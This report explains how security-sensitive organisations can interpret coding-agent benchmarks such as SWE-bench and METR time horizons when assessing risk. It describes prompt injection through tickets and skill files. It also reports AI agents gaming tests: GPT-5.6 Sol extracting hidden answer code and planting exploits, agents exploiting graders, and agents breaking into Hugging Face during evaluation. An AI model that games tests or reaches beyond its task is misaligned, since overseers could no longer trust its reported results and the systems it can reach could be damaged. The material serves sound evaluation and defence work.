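# Using benchmark results to assess the risk of AI coding agents in security-sensitive organisations

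## Coding agents, benchmark scores and risk assessments

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and carry out a programming task over many steps. Software teams use such agents to fix bugs, write tests and update old code. A bank, power company or government agency that wants to use one has to decide which of its systems the agent may access, and the most readily available evidence is usually a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, usually designed to compare models or agents. A security team, however, has to estimate what could go wrong in its own systems, how often, and how much harm it would do. Published scores provide only some of the numbers needed for that estimate.

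### One bug fix, from ticket to merged change

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The model only produces text. The harness is the software around it that opens files, runs programs and supplies the model's tools, instructions, memory and permissions.

Suppose a customer complains that a bank's payment form rejects 29 February. A support worker pastes the complaint into a ticket, and a developer assigns the ticket to GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. According to GitHub, the agent combines the task's text with other relevant context to form a prompt for the language model, so an outsider's words reach the model before any work begins. GitHub allows only people with write access to the repository (the project's store of code and its history) to start the agent, withholds comments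 from anyone else, and filters out hidden characters. These precautions don't remove a visible sentence that the support worker copied in good faith.

The agent then works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and all such products follow the same basic pattern. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The loop ends when the model returns a final message, which may take hundreds of tool calls. For the payment form, the agent might search for the code that checks dates, edit a line, run the tests, read the error and edit again.

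The loop also explains why text from outsiders is a persistent problem. Everything a tool returns, such as an error message, a third-party library's manual or a web page, joins the same prompt as the developer's instructions. Bolin notes that each message in the prompt has a role, which indicates how much weight its content should have. Roles do not guarantee that the agent will ignore malicious instructions, so an attacker can still use prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. Attackers can also use skill files, the folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to do a particular kind of work. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*.

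The damage a command can do depends partly on the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a running agent can reach. Barbaste and colleagues found that five of the eleven systems shipped without one, and that the sandbox in Anthropic's Claude Code was optional in the version they examined. Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, they found, have sandboxes for all three major desktop operating systems. But according to Bolin, even Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool, so tools that a user connects from outside have to enforce their own limits.

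At the same stage, the bank's tests may need a secret, such as the password for a test database, and any command that runs where the password is stored may be able to read it. Gemini CLI removes credentials from the environment before each command, identifying them by patterns in their names such as TOKEN, SECRET and KEY. Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com* describes a stricter arrangement, in which the agent receives only secrets that someone has added to an environment set aside for it, and can open only the repository it is working on. A firewall, on by default, restricts its internet access.

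When the tests pass, the agent pushes its change to a single branch (a separate line of the code's history) and opens a draft pull request (a proposal to merge the change). Automatic checks scan the new code for vulnerabilities. GitHub requires a human to review and merge the draft, and the person who asked for the change cannot approve it. This process helps keep bad code out, but it cannot stop a password from leaking while the agent is working, before the reviewer opens the pull request.

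### What goes into a benchmark score

A benchmark score such as 75% depends on five choices: which tasks to use, which harness to run the agent in, how many attempts to allow at each task, what to count as success, and how to average the results.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) calls the benchmark tasks a convenience sample, meaning that they were chosen because they were available rather than drawn at random from all the work that matters.

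*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* also cites a review by Zhu and colleagues (2025) that found serious flaws in seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks. In those seven, either a trivial agent could pass without the skill being tested, or the grader gave credit for wrong answers.

A benchmark score reflects both the model and its harness. (An "evaluation harness" is different software, which runs an agent through the tasks and grades it.) Barbaste and colleagues dropped a column of scores from their comparison because developers had reported the figures themselves, using different models and configurations. They also noticed that the reported results for an agent of roughly 100 lines of code on a common bug-fixing benchmark are in the same range as those for systems a thousand times its size. Most of the extra code in the large systems goes into safety, user experience and extensibility,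 so an organisation could choose between two agents with nearly equal scores and get very different permission systems.

A benchmark score can change substantially depending on how repeated attempts are counted. An agent that solves a task in nine runs out of ten scores 90% for a single attempt. A stricter measure, pass^k, estimates the chance that k independent attempts all succeed. For a task with c successes in m runs, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the estimate as C(c, k) / C(m, k), the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain no failure, and averages it over the tasks. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 5, the estimate is 126 / 252, or 50%. Other benchmarks count a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds, which raises the score above the single-attempt figure.

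The scoring rule can be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of 13 agents on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which the agent handles requests from simulated airline customers, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. The same agents had an average pass^5 of 40.0% on the remaining 25 tasks, compared with a reported 20.8%.

These problems affect rankings less than absolute scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* reports experiments on eight benchmarks in which rankings were more reliable than absolute scores. On one web-browsing benchmark, the predictions of absolute scores were less accurate than guessing the average score for every agent, but the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. This helps an organisation choose between two products, but it is much less useful for finding out whether an agent's failure rate is 1% or 5%.

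External validity is whether a result found under test conditions holds where the agent will be used. Kirgis and colleagues distinguish it from internal validity, which is whether the score reflects the capability it is supposed to measure. The same test limit can affect either one, depending on what the score is meant to show. Suppose a test stops every run after a fixed amount of computation. If the score is meant to show what the agent can do, the limit may hide some of its ability, which is a problem of internal validity. If the score is meant to show only what the agent can do under that limit, it may be accurate but still not apply to a bank that sets a different limit. The bank's code, tools, permissions and attackers will also differ from the test's, and the only way to find out how much this matters is to run the agent on the bank's own work.

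### What a risk assessment asks

A risk assessment starts from a specific event, such as "while working on a ticket, the agent sends the test database's password to an outside server". "The agent is unsafe" is too vague to assess. The assessor estimates how likely the event is over some period, such as a year, and how large the loss would be. The assessor then considers the controls, which are measures that reduce the event's likelihood or the resulting loss, and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the organisation has applied them. Someone with the authority to do so has to accept or refuse the residual risk.

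Six national cyber agencies recommend a similar exercise in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance issued under the name of the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC). They advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks for now. Reversibility merits separate assessment because a developer can undo a bad edit on a branch by deleting the branch, but nobody can recall a customer file from a stranger's server.

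In the password example, the firewall makes the event less likely. Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs, limits the loss. A thief gains little from a password that opens a database of invented customers. An agent's blast radius is everything that could be damaged or disclosed if the agent fails or is taken over. A team can work out much of the blast radius from its own list of accounts and permissions, without any benchmark score.

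### Four questions, four kinds of figure

Published figures bear mainly on likelihood, and they bear on four separate questions about it.

| Question | Published figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent do the work? | Functional correctness | Share of tasks in which the code passes the tests of what it should do |
| | Time horizon | Length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate |
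| Is the code it writes secure? | Secure-and-correct rate | Share of tasks in which the code works and also lacks the vulnerability that the task tests for |
| Can an outsider steer it? | Attack success rate | Share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's aim |
| Will it take out-of-scope actions? | Rate of out-of-scope actions | Share of test runs in which the agent, without an attacker's prompting, does something its task did not authorise |

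Figures for the last two questions often appear in a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model at release.

The evidence does not support assuming that a more capable agent is a more careful one, so a good answer to one question cannot stand in for answers to the others. Yang and colleagues observe that the standard coding benchmarks emphasise correct performance over robustness to attack. In the airline test, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal pass^5 scores, yet Kirgis and colleagues found that simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking company policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are old models and the comparison rests on 13 tasks, so the ratio deserves little weight, but the result shows that agents with similar scores for the work can differ in how well they resist pressure.

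Steering and out-of-scope action are easy to confuse because they can cause the same loss. GitHub's *Customize the agent firewall* cites both malicious instructions and "surprising behavior" from the agent itself as reasons to restrict internet access. The same firewall guards against both, but their likelihoods need different tests. An attack test measures what happens when somebody plants instructions, so it can provide little evidence about whether an agent will exceed its task unprompted.

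A low rate of harm in a test may also reflect an agent's lack of capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent-safety benchmarks, notes that AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks and scores whether they complete them. An agent that tries to do harm and fails therefore counts as safe, and that safety would be lost if a more competent successor replaced it.

None of these figures measures the size of the loss when an agent fails. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent that fails through a small syntax error and one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the code both score zero for the task. The audit's outside measures, which include resistance to prompts designed to defeat a model's restrictions, do not estimate harm in deployment either. A benchmark can hardly measure that harm, because it depends on which systems the agent will be able to reach, and outside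 testers do not know this. The same deletion takes an afternoon to repair in a test copy but perhaps does much more damage in a live payment system.

### From one exposure to many

A published rate usually describes one attempt, while a risk assessment covers a period in which there may be thousands. Let p be the chance that the event happens in a single exposure. The chance that it does not happen is 1 − p. If the exposures are independent, the chance that it happens in none of n exposures is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is whatever is left:

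1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, so a rate that looks negligible for one ticket is more likely than not to produce at least one failure over a hundred. To keep the chance of any failure in those hundred exposures below 5%, p would have to be no more than about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. A test of a few hundred runs cannot establish a rate that low, even if no run fails.

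An attack success rate applies only to runs in which an attacker has planted something, so only those runs count as exposures. If the bank's agent handles 10,000 tickets a year and 20 contain an attack, n is 20. In practice, the bank does not know how many tickets contain an attack, and it cannot get that number from a benchmark.

The assumption of independence is the weaker part of the calculation. Copies of an agent share a model and a harness, so their failures tend to have common causes. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the chosen version has a flaw that makes it fail every time, and that otherwise it never fails. The chance of at least one failure in 100 exposures is then 1%, far below the 63% calculated under independence, but if the flaw is present, all 100 exposures fail. The expected number of failures is one with or without independence. If the assessor knows only that each exposure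 carries a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 100 exposures could be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

Other kinds of dependence change p over time. An attacker whose first ticket fails can reword it and try again, and a ticket that works can be sent many times. Some agents keep memories between sessions, so text planted in one session may still affect later ones. ASD's ACSC warns of cascading failures where several agents work together: if one agent fully trusts another, an attacker who compromises the second can affect the first and any others that rely on it. The formula would treat these failures as independent draws, even though a single planted sentence could have caused them all.

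## SWE-bench: what a high score for fixing software tells a security team

SWE-bench is a family of benchmarks in which coding agents fix bugs and add features in real software projects. AI companies routinely report its scores when they release models, so a security team that looks up an agent will probably find this number first. The score measures functional correctness, which helps indicate whether the agent can do the work. Even for that purpose, it has well-documented faults, some of which inflate it and others of which lower it.

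### From an old bug report to a graded patch

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the first version of *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular open-source Python projects. They kept a pull request only if the project had merged it, it resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request), and it changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after the fix, and dropped any pull request in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

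Suppose the payment form that rejects 29 February belonged to one of those projects. The agent would receive the complaint and the code as it stood before the developer's fix, but not the fix itself or the tests that came with it. When the agent finishes, the grader applies the agent's changes, called a patch, to the old code and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the developer's fix, and might include a test that enters 29 February and checks that the form accepts it. The second group already passed and must still pass, so that an agent can't succeed by, for example, switching off the date check. The median task has 51 of these regression tests. A task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, and the score is the share of tasks solved.

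SWE-bench grades an agent by running tests on its finished patch, and checks nothing else. A patch could fix how a program handles 29 February and also write every customer's card number to a log file, and it would pass unless one of the tests covered the log. The score would also be the same if the agent had sent a database password to a stranger while writing the patch. This is the benchmark's main limit for a security team, and better tasks would not remove it.

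Early SWE-bench scores are out of date. In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A year later OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500 with clearer descriptions and fairer tests as SWE-bench Verified. The best score on this set had reached 80.9% by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

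A harder version already existed by then. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that 161 of the 500 Verified tasks need a change of only one or two lines, while its own reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. The benchmark has 731 public tasks, 858 that its maker, Scale AI, holds back, and 276 from the private code of startups.

### Two audits and their denominators

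OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, and in February 2026 it advised other developers to stop reporting scores on the benchmark. It had audited 138 problems that one of its older models, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that was missing from the description. For example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a pull request that fixed three. Another 5.1% of the problems had other faults.

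The 59.4% is a share of the 138 problems that models tend to fail, where one would expect to find unfair tests. It comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. OpenAI did not report the same review for the other 362, so 16.4% is a minimum. It is already well above the 5% to 10% of tasks that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated were flawed.

In February, OpenAI recommended using SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. Researchers working with Codex agents judged 200 broken, and a separate group of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

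| | SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | SWE-bench Pro (public), July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that a filter flagged |
| Tasks judged faulty | 82 | 200 (agent-assisted) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 69.9% or 87.1% |
| Share of the whole set | 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

The headline figures of 59.4% and 30% therefore have different denominators. OpenAI found faults in a larger share of the whole set for Pro than for Verified, even though 59.4% is the higher figure. In *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, one participant gives a short, informal account of an audit of the whole set, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%, also a substantial minority.

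### Why the broken tasks can't simply come off the score

Subtracting the 30% of tasks that are broken is the wrong way to correct an agent's 80% score, and some arithmetic shows how far off the resulting 50% is.

In the eight months before the July audit, the best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. An agent with the latter score passed 587 of the 731 tasks and failed 144. If 30% of the tasks are broken, then 219 are broken and 512 are sound. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, the agent must have passed the other 75 broken tasks. In that case, it also passed all 512 sound tasks. If it instead passed all 219 broken tasks, it passed 368 sound ones, or 72%. Its score on the sound tasks is therefore between 72% and 100%.

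Narrowing the range would require knowing what is wrong with each broken task. Strict tests and vague descriptions lower the score by making correct fixes fail, while tests with low coverage raise it by letting incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI's engineers judged low coverage to be the main fault in 9.4% of the public set (about 69 tasks), while the agent-assisted review found the figure to be 4.1% (about 30 tasks). These tasks matter most to a security team, because a fix that passes may still be incomplete.

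The audit of Verified was poorly suited to finding tasks with lenient tests, because OpenAI selected problems that o3 often failed, and models usually pass tasks with lenient tests. The 16.4% therefore mostly reflects errors that make agents look worse than they are. It does not estimate how often errors make them look better.

### Answers the agent has already seen

Most agents should fail a task if its tests require something that the description never mentions. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning identified the parameter and roughly which release of the software had introduced it.

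This is training contamination, where a model's training data includes the test questions or their answers. It is hard to avoid when the tasks come from popular public code. To look for more of it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each Verified task over 15 turns: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task for at least some problems, and Gemini did so from the task's ID alone. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, though OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases. OpenAI also published examples rather than a count of contaminated tasks for each model, so scores can't be adjusted for contamination.

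An agent can also find the answer during the test, because the repository's history may contain the later fix. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after it found some models copying solutions this way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Some developers now prevent this themselves. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), the report on a scientific model of that name, mentions changing the official test image to keep agents from reading answers in the history. The change is sensible, but it means two scores labelled "SWE-bench Pro" may come from different tests.

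A bank's agent would have neither kind of help, because the bank's code should not be in anyone's training data and the fix for an open ticket doesn't exist yet. In September 2025, Deng and colleagues reported that GPT-5 solved 41.8% of Pro's public tasks and 15.7% of the tasks from startups' private code. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 42.7% to 9.1%. These models are now old, and contamination may not explain the whole gap, because the private tasks may have been harder. But an organisation with private code should give more weight to scores on private code when a developer publishes them.

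SWE-bench Pro also gives agents help that a support ticket seldom provides. Each problem comes with a list of requirements that people wrote with reference to the tests. Where necessary, it also includes the names of the functions and classes that the tests expect. Deng and colleagues added this information to make the grading fair, but as a result the score leaves out much of the work of finding out what the customer meant.

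### Whether a maintainer would merge the patch

Passing the tests is also a lower standard than the one software teams use. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured the difference in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, from three of the 12 projects in Verified, covering 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of those patches, 265 had passed the automated grader.

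Maintainers' decisions are noisy, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the grader's pass rate (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise.

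Reviewers rejected some patches over style or the project's conventions. They rejected others because they broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem, even though they had passed every test. A bank should worry more about this second group. The review form had no category for security, so the study can't show how many patches introduced a vulnerability.

There are good reasons not to apply the figure of one half to a current agent. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise after a review, and METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked on old issues without their usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the human patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR found only weak evidence that the gap was widening over time, and the trend disappeared in some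 versions of the analysis.

But the gap appeared in all three projects. A bank that merged every patch that passed its tests would be relying on a check that these maintainers often overruled. The bank still needs people to review pull requests, and it should include their time when calculating what the agent saves.

### High scores with nothing solved

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated how high a score an agent could get without solving any tasks. They built BenchJack, an automated auditor that inspects a benchmark's software for weaknesses and writes a program to exploit them. The program had to run through the benchmark's official entry point and could use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

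BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. The nine included SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The exception was AgentBench, where the mixture of tasks kept the score below 90%. BenchJack found 219 flaws in total. The most damaging arose where the agent and the grader shared an environment, or where the grader relied on results the agent could alter.

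This shows that false scores are possible, but not that any published score is false. Evidence about what agents do unprompted has to come from ordinary runs. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) provides some from a benchmark of 20 very long programming tasks, of which current frontier agents solve fewer than 30%. Agents tried to exploit the environment or the grader in 13.8% of runs, even though the benchmark's makers had reviewed the tests for such shortcuts. An organisation reading a score should therefore ask whether anyone checked the logs of the successful runs.

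Repairs help some benchmarks more than others. After one round of patches, BenchJack could still exploit SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks' basic design, in which the agent and the grader share an environment and a small code change cannot separate them. On four benchmarks with sounder designs, including SWE-bench Pro, repeated repairs brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10%.

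*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) presents SplitBench, a system that separates running the tests from judging the results. One task is to extend a small scripting language so that `"abcdef"[::2]` returns `"ace"`. An ordinary test runs the expression and checks for `"ace"` in the same environment, where the agent's code can interfere with the check. SplitBench copies the agent's files into a fresh environment without network access and runs the expression there. It then passes the output to a separate program, which holds the expected answer and compares the two, so a forged report of success does not earn a pass.

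Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks from two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, to SplitBench. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, Artificial Analysis adopted DeepSWE in place of SWE-bench Pro. SplitBench agreed with the original graders on 98.7% of 1,374 gradings of ordinary attempts. Houlamy and colleagues then instructed an agent to cheat, giving it access to all the grading code but not to the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 126 of the agent's 168 completed attempts (75%), and no attempt succeeded through a flaw in SplitBench itself. Most of the DeepSWE conversions still accept the original test runner's report for regression tests, which leaves a gap in the protection.

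Most of the successful cheating exploited weak tests that SplitBench had inherited. In at least 34 of the 180 tasks (19%), the original tests accept work that doesn't solve the task. For example, one task is to count the tokens in a dataset, but its test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the answer file, so a file containing every number below ten million passed. The attacker made only two attempts at each task, so a more persistent one might find more weak tests. These results don't show how often an ordinary agent passes because of weak tests, but they suggest that moving to a newer benchmark or a secure grader won't by itself get rid of them.

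### Old tasks and single runs

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) identifies three weaknesses in agent benchmarks: vulnerability to attack, staleness and variation between runs. The paper focuses on benchmarks in which agents hunt for vulnerabilities. These are the most vulnerable to attack because the skills an agent needs for the task also help it cheat. But the paper notes that none of the three weaknesses is unique to this kind of benchmark.

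On the first weakness, Abdelnabi and colleagues object to relying on the agent's good behaviour. The agent may find it easier to break the test environment than to do the task, so the environment has to be more secure than the target inside it. In an extreme case in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while searching for material related to their test tasks. The researchers recommend strong isolation and canaries, which are hidden random values that an honest agent has no reason to read. If a canary turns up in the agent's output, nobody should trust the score.

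Any fixed set of tasks goes out of date. Projects publish fixes, people write about them, and models train on both, so a score can rise without any gain in skill. New kinds of problem also never enter the set. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s that were obsolete within two years but stayed in use for over a decade. They would prefer a benchmark whose tasks are updated as the world changes, like the basket of goods in a consumer price index. OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Pro within about five months, so a procurement document that cites last year's scores may well rely on a benchmark that its sponsors no longer support.

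Variation between runs matters because the same agent may write a secure solution the first time and a vulnerable one the second. Suppose two agents both score 80%. One solves the same 80% of tasks every time and fails the rest, while the other has an 80% chance on every task. The first agent's pass^5, the rate at which it solves a task in all five of five runs, is 80%. The second's is 0.8^5, or about 33%. A bank could learn which tickets to keep away from the first agent, but the second might fail on any ticket. A single published percentage omits the worst case, the variance and the frequency of security-critical failures, all of which Abdelnabi and colleagues want benchmarks to report alongside the average.

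### What a bank can do with the number

Benchmarks are still useful for ruling agents out. An agent that solves 20% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks has solved 146. Even if it failed all 219 broken tasks unfairly, it would have solved only 146 of the 512 sound ones, or 29%. Leaked answers and lenient tests could only have raised its score. If the harness was reasonable, the bank can drop this agent without paying for a trial.

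SWE-bench scores are also useful for comparing agents tested under the same conditions. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* uses the same set-up for every model, so the harness can't explain differences in their scores. Every model also faces the same faulty tasks, though contamination can still favour one model over another. Under these conditions, a gap of 20 points probably reflects a real difference in ability. A gap of two points is about 15 tasks in a set with some 219 broken ones, and shouldn't outweigh a difference between two products' permission systems. METR, despite its criticism, does not dispute that people can use benchmarks to compare models.

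In the bank's risk assessment, a high score supports only the claim that the agent can probably produce patches that pass the tests for well-described issues in public projects. That is a reason to run a trial, but the score can't be used to estimate p, the chance per ticket that the agent leaks the test database's password, or the chance that its code contains a vulnerability. A high score may even increase the bank's exposure, since developers will give more tickets to an agent that works.

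The trial can borrow SWE-bench's method, which Jimenez and colleagues say will work on any Python repository with little manual effort. The bank could take 50 closed tickets, restore the code to its state before each fix, remove the later history, and run the agent with the harness and permissions it plans to use. Its developers would then decide which patches to merge, with some past human fixes mixed in and the authors' names removed. If they accept 30 of the agent's 50 patches, the estimated acceptance rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 74%. The interval is wide, but the estimate is based on the bank's own code and reviewers. Running the agent several times on each ticket would show how much its results vary. Someone should also read the logs for commands, file accesses and network requests that the ticket did not call for, because the hidden tests do not check for them.

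## METR's time horizons: from half of the tasks to production reliability

A time horizon measures an agent's ability in hours of skilled human work. The best-known horizons use a success rate of 50%, and METR, which devised the measure, does not have enough data to find the equivalent figure for 99%. A manager therefore can't infer from a horizon of nearly five hours that an agent can do an afternoon's work unsupervised.

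### Timing people, then running agents

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time-horizon metric with 170 tasks. A person needs a few seconds for 66 of them, for example to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take between one minute and 30 hours, and the other seven are machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each.

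METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human times.

An agent then attempts each task about eight times, and METR counts each run as a success or a failure. It fits this curve to the results:

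p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the task's length. METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, p is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of t, so each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 80%, and Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

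A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may be much more or less than 50% likely to solve a particular two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The hours in a time horizon measure how long a skilled person who is new to the code would take. Agents usually finish much faster. On a few issues from METR's own repository, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and the agents' success rates matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. By that ratio, a fix that takes a bank's own developer 20 minutes could take between 1 hour 40 minutes and 6 hours on METR's scale. The ratio is rough because it comes from so few issues.

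### From 50% to 99%

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points determine the whole curve. Rearranging the formula gives the task length for any success rate:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

With h = 289 minutes, p = 0.8 and t = 27 minutes, 1/β is about 1.71. The middle column below uses that value. The last column is for a hypothetical case in which the 80% horizon is twice as long and the 50% horizon is unchanged.

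| Success rate | Task length, from the reported figures | Task length, if the 80% horizon were 54 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 27 min | 54 min |
| 95% | about 2 min | about 8 min |
| 99% | about 7 seconds | about 67 seconds |

The 95% and 99% rows extrapolate beyond the data. They are too sensitive to the 80% horizon to be estimates of how reliable Opus 4.5 is. In the last column, doubling that horizon multiplies the 99% figure by ten. Such a doubling is quite possible, since some of the other reasonable curves METR (2026) tried in March doubled the 80% horizons of recent models.

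The logistic curve fits very easy tasks particularly badly. It predicts almost certain success on them, but models occasionally fail, and a few such failures flatten the whole curve. To show this, METR took the results of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results were now strictly better. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

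Opus 4.5 may therefore be much more reliable on short tasks than the table suggests, but the published horizons can't establish that. In a post on the metric's limitations, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. The original suite had 170 tasks across all lengths, so a horizon from it cannot support a claim of high reliability, whether in a vendor's proposal or a bank's risk assessment.

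Even the 50% figure is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. When METR (2026) moved in January to a larger suite of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate rose from 289 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 and from 138 to 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs.

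### GPT-5.6 Sol's three horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the tests.

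METR normally marks cheating as failure, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the runs with cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement.

The suite also has too few long tasks to settle the matter. It contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has human times for only five of them and estimates for the rest. Only five tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and none is longer than 30 hours. A horizon of 270 hours is therefore at least nine times the length of any task the model attempted. METR warns on its tracker that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

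A handful of tasks can change the result substantially because so few hard ones are left. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks it had made public. Most of the difference came from a few research problems that the model solved unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

An assessor should care more about Sol's cheating than about its time horizon. METR notes that task wording and the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate it measured won't apply to a bank. But if a bank gives Sol a ticket whose tests are hard to pass, Sol might still look for a way around them.

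### Longer tests and messier work

METR's newest measurement dates from November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated its evaluations of public models. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none useful.

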